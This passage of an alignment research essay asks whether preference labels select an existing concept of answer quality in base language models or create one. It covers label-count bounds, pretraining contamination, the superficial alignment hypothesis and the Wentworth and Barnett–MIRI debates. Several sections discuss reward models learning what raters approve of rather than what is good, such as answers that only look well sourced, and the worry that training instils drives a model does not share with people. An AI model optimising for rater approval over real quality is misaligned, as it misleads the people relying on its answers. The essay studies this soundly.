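- Selection: one feature $f_j$ already orders responses roughly as people do, so $r\approx f_j$ or $r\approx -f_j$. The labels only have to identify $j$ and the sign.
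- Reweighting: no single feature orders responses this way, but a weighted sum does, so $r\approx\sum_i w_i f_i$. The labels set the weights.
- Creation: no simple combination of existing features works. Training has to change the network until it computes something new.

| Measurement | Selection | Reweighting | Creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best readout from the frozen base model | accurate, from one feature | accurate, from several features together | near chance |
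| Labels needed | few | more when more features matter | many |
| Labels from one subject, tested on another | the ranking carries over | it carries over where the same weights suit | little carries over |
| Same labels, different base models | results differ where the models' concepts differ | results differ where the labels leave weights open | differences shrink as labels accumulate |

Selection and reweighting are less distinct than their formulas suggest. A weighted sum of features is itself a direction in the model's hidden-state space, so a researcher who used labels to find that direction could call it one feature or a mixture of twenty. The distinction is meaningful only if a feature must already play some part in how the model works before any labels are used.

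### What having a concept could mean

Ranking pairs of responses better than chance is the weakest test of whether a model has a concept of quality. A program that only counts words passes whenever raters prefer longer answers, though nobody would say it has such a concept.

A harder test is whether a model can answer a direct question about a concept. The largest GPT-2 passed a version of this test by identifying whether a text contained a threat. Failing is weaker evidence than passing, because a base model may fail due to the question's format rather than because it lacks the concept.

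The strictest test is whether an internal feature causes behavior. A researcher changes the hidden states along some direction and checks whether the model's verdicts or writing change to match. The direction that separated agreement from disagreement in base models may not pass this test, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

A model could also judge the quality of answers internally and still fail to pick the better of two when asked. In a help forum, the reply after an answer might be "Thanks, that fixed it" or "Still broken". Predicting which one comes next requires some judgment of the answer, so next-token training favors computing one. But that training doesn't require the network to report its judgment when asked.

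### How many labels a choice takes

Hoeffding's inequality gave about 738 labels for measuring one score's accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Now take $N$ candidate scores, all fixed before anyone looks at the labels. The bound on the chance that at least one measurement misses by $\epsilon$ or more is $N$ times as large. Setting it equal to $\delta$ and solving for the number of labels gives

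$$K=\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For a million candidates with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the number of labels needed is $17.5/0.005\approx 3{,}500$. That is less than five times the number needed for one candidate, because $N$ appears only inside the logarithm. A trillion candidates would need about 6,300 labels.

With 3,500 labels, a developer can pick the candidate with the best measured accuracy and know its true accuracy to within 5 points. The pick could still be up to 10 points worse than the best candidate, if luck raised the pick's measured accuracy and lowered the best candidate's. Getting within 5 points of the best takes about 14,000 labels by the same formula. These numbers are so large because the labels are noisy. If one candidate matched every label, about 340 labels would be enough to eliminate every candidate that is wrong more than 5% of the time.

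If preference labels select an existing concept, a few thousand should therefore be enough to get good results. Such results also count against the view that labels create the concept. If none of the million candidates were related to quality, the selected one would score near chance, and more labels would only confirm this.

But the formula applies to any list of candidates. Suppose that quality depends on six features, including accuracy, relevance and clarity, and that each can have one of ten weights. There are $10^6$ ways to set the weights, so the formula again gives 3,500 labels. The fact that few labels are needed is therefore as consistent with reweighting features as with selecting a concept.

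Real training doesn't choose from a short fixed list, either. A linear probe with 2,048 weights, the size Kirin used, has $2^{32{,}768}$ possible settings if each weight takes 16 bits. According to the formula, about 4.5 million labels are then enough, but fewer may do, and Kirin's probe learned something from 32,000. Training probably reaches only a small part of the possible settings, and pretraining has a large influence on which part.

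### What the base model may already have read

The argument from few labels assumes that the base model hadn't seen preference information. That assumption is fairly safe for Pythia, whose training corpus, the Pile, dates from before transcripts of chat assistants became widely available. But it isn't safe for OLMo 2, a newer open model whose pretraining corpus includes such transcripts. Šekrst (2026) compared the two families in *Who Put the I in AI?* to find out where language models' statements about themselves come from.

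Even a small share of assistant transcripts in the pretraining text could matter a great deal. Šekrst puts instruction tuning at around 0.6 billion tokens and pretraining at 4 trillion. If one pretraining token in 6,700 came from assistant dialogue, the base model would have trained on as much of it as instruction tuning later supplies.

The presence of transcripts in a corpus doesn't show what a model learned from them, though. Šekrst counted the stock phrases assistants use to deny being conscious and found them almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the instruction data. So a corpus can include some chat and still contain little of what the model will later learn from tuning. Preference information is harder to search for than stock phrases because people express it in so many ways, including "Still broken".

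Contamination also complicates the distinction between creating a concept and selecting one. If a base model learned what a good answer looks like from preference datasets posted online, reward-model training would select an existing concept, but preference labels would have created that concept during pretraining. Anyone who claims that labels select a concept therefore has to specify which labels and which training stage they mean.

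Most released instruct models can't show how well a model ranks responses before preference training, because developers have already aligned them to human preferences, according to *Infinity Instruct* (2025). Models with public intermediate stages are more useful. With OLMo 2, Šekrst found that training on demonstrations made first-person AI language the default and that preference optimization then suppressed the model's remaining claims to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the study examined self-description rather than answer quality, but the same stage-by-stage comparison would work for ranking accuracy.

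The cleanest evidence comes from older models, such as Pythia 1B and GPT-2, whose training data contained little chat. But this evidence covers only simple distinctions, such as agreement or threats.

Even GPT-2's likelihoods ranked most of the synthetic GPT-J pairs correctly. A thousand labels on pairs like these would produce an accurate reward model under any of the accounts, because the model would quickly learn to favor fluent responses. The argument from few labels therefore also needs pairs whose responses match in style and length.

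### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known form of the selection idea concerns demonstrations. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The LIMA team collected 1,000 varied prompts, with responses all written in the style of a helpful assistant. URIAL, also from 2023, went further and changed no weights. It gets a base model to follow instructions by putting an explanation of the task and a few examples in the prompt.

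One small result from Šekrst fits the hypothesis. An instruction-tuned model asked to write its own diary described a human day, but when asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI-style content in 12 of 25 entries. The model could write in that style but didn't by default. When Šekrst removed the chat template, tuned models mostly went back to describing themselves as base models do, so much of what they had learned in tuning depended on the template.

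Later tests were less favorable. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplied performance by the same factor, so a thousand examples wouldn't exhaust the gains. The researchers call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They also found that suitable training made models better at using new knowledge, which is hard to describe as a change of style.

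*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by retraining only its final output layer. This retraining reproduced the effects of alignment on safety and toxic language, but not all of its effects on school mathematics and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. If preference labels work similarly, they may only need to select a concept the model already has when the standard is "refuse this kind of request", but may have to do more when the better answer is the correct one.

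Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P:\ \text{score of }P\text{ with access to }\theta\ \ge\ \delta\}$$

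where $P$ is a computer program, including any prompt, training data or extra weights it contains. In this form, the hypothesis holds that many tasks which would need a very long program by themselves need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model.

Without adaptation, three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Randomly initialized networks scored far lower. The researchers could get at most 1.1% from an untrained OLMo 3 7B, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

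With pretraining alone, the 7B model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach maximum performance on GSM8K, while in the fully trained version, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. The researchers take this to mean that later training makes abilities from pretraining easier to reach. They add that the effect may be partly due to both models they compared having seen GSM8K's training problems during that later training.

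Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to the critics. They claim only that a short program is enough for a high score on a task, which can be true even if performance keeps improving with more data. They consider retraining the output layer a poor test of what a model contains, because it gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. These replies work partly because their hypothesis is weaker than the one in *LIMA*, which included the claim that later training teaches only format.

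None of their tasks involves ranking responses, and program length doesn't distinguish selecting one feature from reweighting several. About 20 bits are enough either to name one feature out of a million or to set six weights with ten possible values each. This measure would also count the text of 3,500 preference pairs, which would take up far more space than the 3,500 bits of labels.

### What raters approve and what is good

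If labels select a concept, they may select the wrong one. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) makes the most careful early case for hoping they would select the right one.

Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a person, which would contain everything there is to know about the person's values, though nobody could point to the values in it. Neural networks trained for prediction seem to be different, since in some image models a single neuron or direction responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that matters far away from it. A network with limited capacity has to use such summaries. Wentworth put the chance that prediction-trained systems also end up with a simple representation of human values at about 70%. Wentworth was more confident that they end up with simple representations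 of the things people care about, such as trees and other people.

If a system already represents human values, training on human feedback could select that representation, because using it would score well. But feedback is a proxy for what people value. It has to be good enough to lead the system to its concept of human values, yet noisy enough that the system never does better by modeling how the feedback was produced. Wentworth warned that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He estimated a 10–20% chance that this step would work, assuming the representation exists, and about a 10% chance that the whole path would.

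A commenter, Chris Leong, objected that a good predictor would also represent what people say about values, with a separate version for each of many groups. Labels record what people say, so one of these concepts will probably match the labels better than the values themselves do. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the path to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

Donald Hobson raised a related worry that human values correlate in the training data with smiles, dopamine, presses of the reward button and perhaps bank balances, and that a system that optimized any of these hard enough would produce something terrible. Wentworth answered that the tree neuron came from an image generator trained against an adversary, which would have exploited a concept as crude as "green things". Hobson replied that the network must contain the real concept somewhere to draw good trees, but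 the neuron that researchers found might still track greenness. Wentworth accepted this as plausible. Preference labels could similarly pick out a crude direction even if the network contains a better one.

In real preference data, people sometimes approve of responses that aren't better. Anthropic's crowdworkers often favored replies with broken links, so the concept "looks well sourced" would fit their labels better than "is well sourced".

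An example with invented numbers shows how quickly Wentworth's window could close. Suppose that, before any labels, the model treats "good" as 1,000 times more likely than "what raters approve" to be the standard behind them. The two standards disagree on 2% of pairs, and on those pairs the raters choose the response they approve of 70% of the time. An ideal learner's log-odds then shift toward approval by an average of

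$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 0.34$$

for each disputed pair. Odds of 1,000 to 1 are log-odds of 6.9, so about 20 disputed pairs, or roughly 1,000 labels in all, cancel the head start. Neural networks aren't ideal learners, and the real numbers are unknown. But reward models often train on tens of thousands of pairs or more, and collecting more labels of the same kind makes this problem worse.

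### Understanding values and acting on them

A related dispute is over what it would prove if a language model did contain the right concept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that advanced AI will be very hard to control. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should have made them more optimistic.

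Barnett distinguishes three things an AI system might do: understand human values in some hidden way, provide a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, or want good outcomes. Barnett reads MIRI's earlier writing as treating the usable function as a hard problem in itself, largely because human values are complex, and claims that GPT-4 comes close to solving it. Anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer, or that MIRI ever expected AI to misunderstand people.

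Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what a system prefers, and that complexity matters because all that detail has to get into its preferences. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, similarly remembers the older argument as being that an AI could of course learn about human values by reading, "but the hard bit is in making it care." Bensinger had made the point earlier with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

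In the discussion under Barnett's post, one participant restated the argument in terms of message length, saying that a programmer no longer has to write out human values and can give the short instruction to ask GPT what is good. An opponent answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short and solves nothing. Others found the analogy unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. Similarly, a concept that a few thousand preference labels can pick out has a short description in terms of the model, but that doesn't show how well the concept will hold up when a system is optimized against it.

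In another exchange, a defender of MIRI's view argued that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but doesn't correct bad preferences. A critic replied that training corrects whatever its designers choose to penalize, including bad conduct. Preference training does provide such a correction, but if Leong is right, it corrects the model toward what raters approve of.

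Stephen McAleese reasoned that a reward model should contain everything the pretrained language model knows, because it starts from that model. He also saw no clear line between what a system predicts and what it prefers. This is a fair description of where training starts, but fine-tuning needn't connect all this knowledge to the reward. A reward model also only scores responses, and the assistant trained on those scores is a separate system with its own dispositions.

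Ranking accuracy is evidence only about what a model understands, and both sides accept that language models can understand a lot. GPT-4 is also poor evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI had trained it on human preferences before Barnett could test it on ethical questions. Later writing has not settled what motives models acquire. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will produce alien drives. One reason the essay gives for doubting this is that pretraining on so much human writing plausibly gives models human-like representations.

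A model may learn some concepts in pretraining but not others. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that a safe AI needs values such as "low impact", which people don't hold and so don't show in their writing. Another replied that people do write about these ideas. If the first commenter is right, labels for "low impact" would have to create a concept, even if labels for "helpful" only select one.

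### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Filtering the training corpus would measure the effect of contamination. A team could train two base models of the same size on the same text, but remove chat transcripts, preference datasets and discussions of assistants' answers from one corpus. Both models would then train on the same demonstrations, to learn the format, and on the same few thousand labels. If the filtered model learned just as quickly on pairs matched for style, its concept of a good answer would have to come from ordinary writing. If it learned much more slowly, earlier preference data would explain part of what looks like selection in current models. A stricter filter could also remove reviews and forum votes, but it couldn't remove every judgment, because people judge things in almost everything they write.

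Invented preferences would give the number of labels a scale. Internal Coherence Maximization couldn't guess that someone preferred poems mentioning the sun, but a reward model should learn this from a few labels, since the base model recognizes the word. A researcher could compare three made-up standards on the same responses:

- whether the response mentions the sun, which requires one existing feature
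- a fixed weighted total of six existing features
- whether the number of letters in the response is a multiple of seven, for which a base model is unlikely to have a feature

Each invented standard gives a curve of accuracy against the number of labels, and a researcher could compare these curves with the one for real preferences. The researcher would have to reverse some of the invented labels at random to match the rate at which people disagree. Otherwise the invented standards would look easier to learn than they are.

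To tell selection from reweighting, a researcher would have to change the network's internal states. They could use preference pairs about medicine to find a direction in a base model that separates sound advice from harmful advice. They could then remove that direction from the hidden states and train a reward model on preference pairs about law. Learning should be much slower if the model has one general concept of harmful advice, but only a little slower if it has many separate features, since most of those should survive the removal. Adding the direction while the base model writes about law would test whether the direction affects the model's behavior.

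To test for Wentworth's window, a team would need two sets of labels for the same pairs of responses, one from quick raters and one from experts with time to check facts. It would train reward models on increasing numbers of the quick labels and test them on the pairs where the two groups disagree. If the window exists, the models' rankings of these pairs should match the experts' labels when trained on few quick labels, then shift to match the quick raters' as the number grows. There should be enough disputed pairs, since researchers on OpenAI's summarization project revised many of their quick judgments after discussion.
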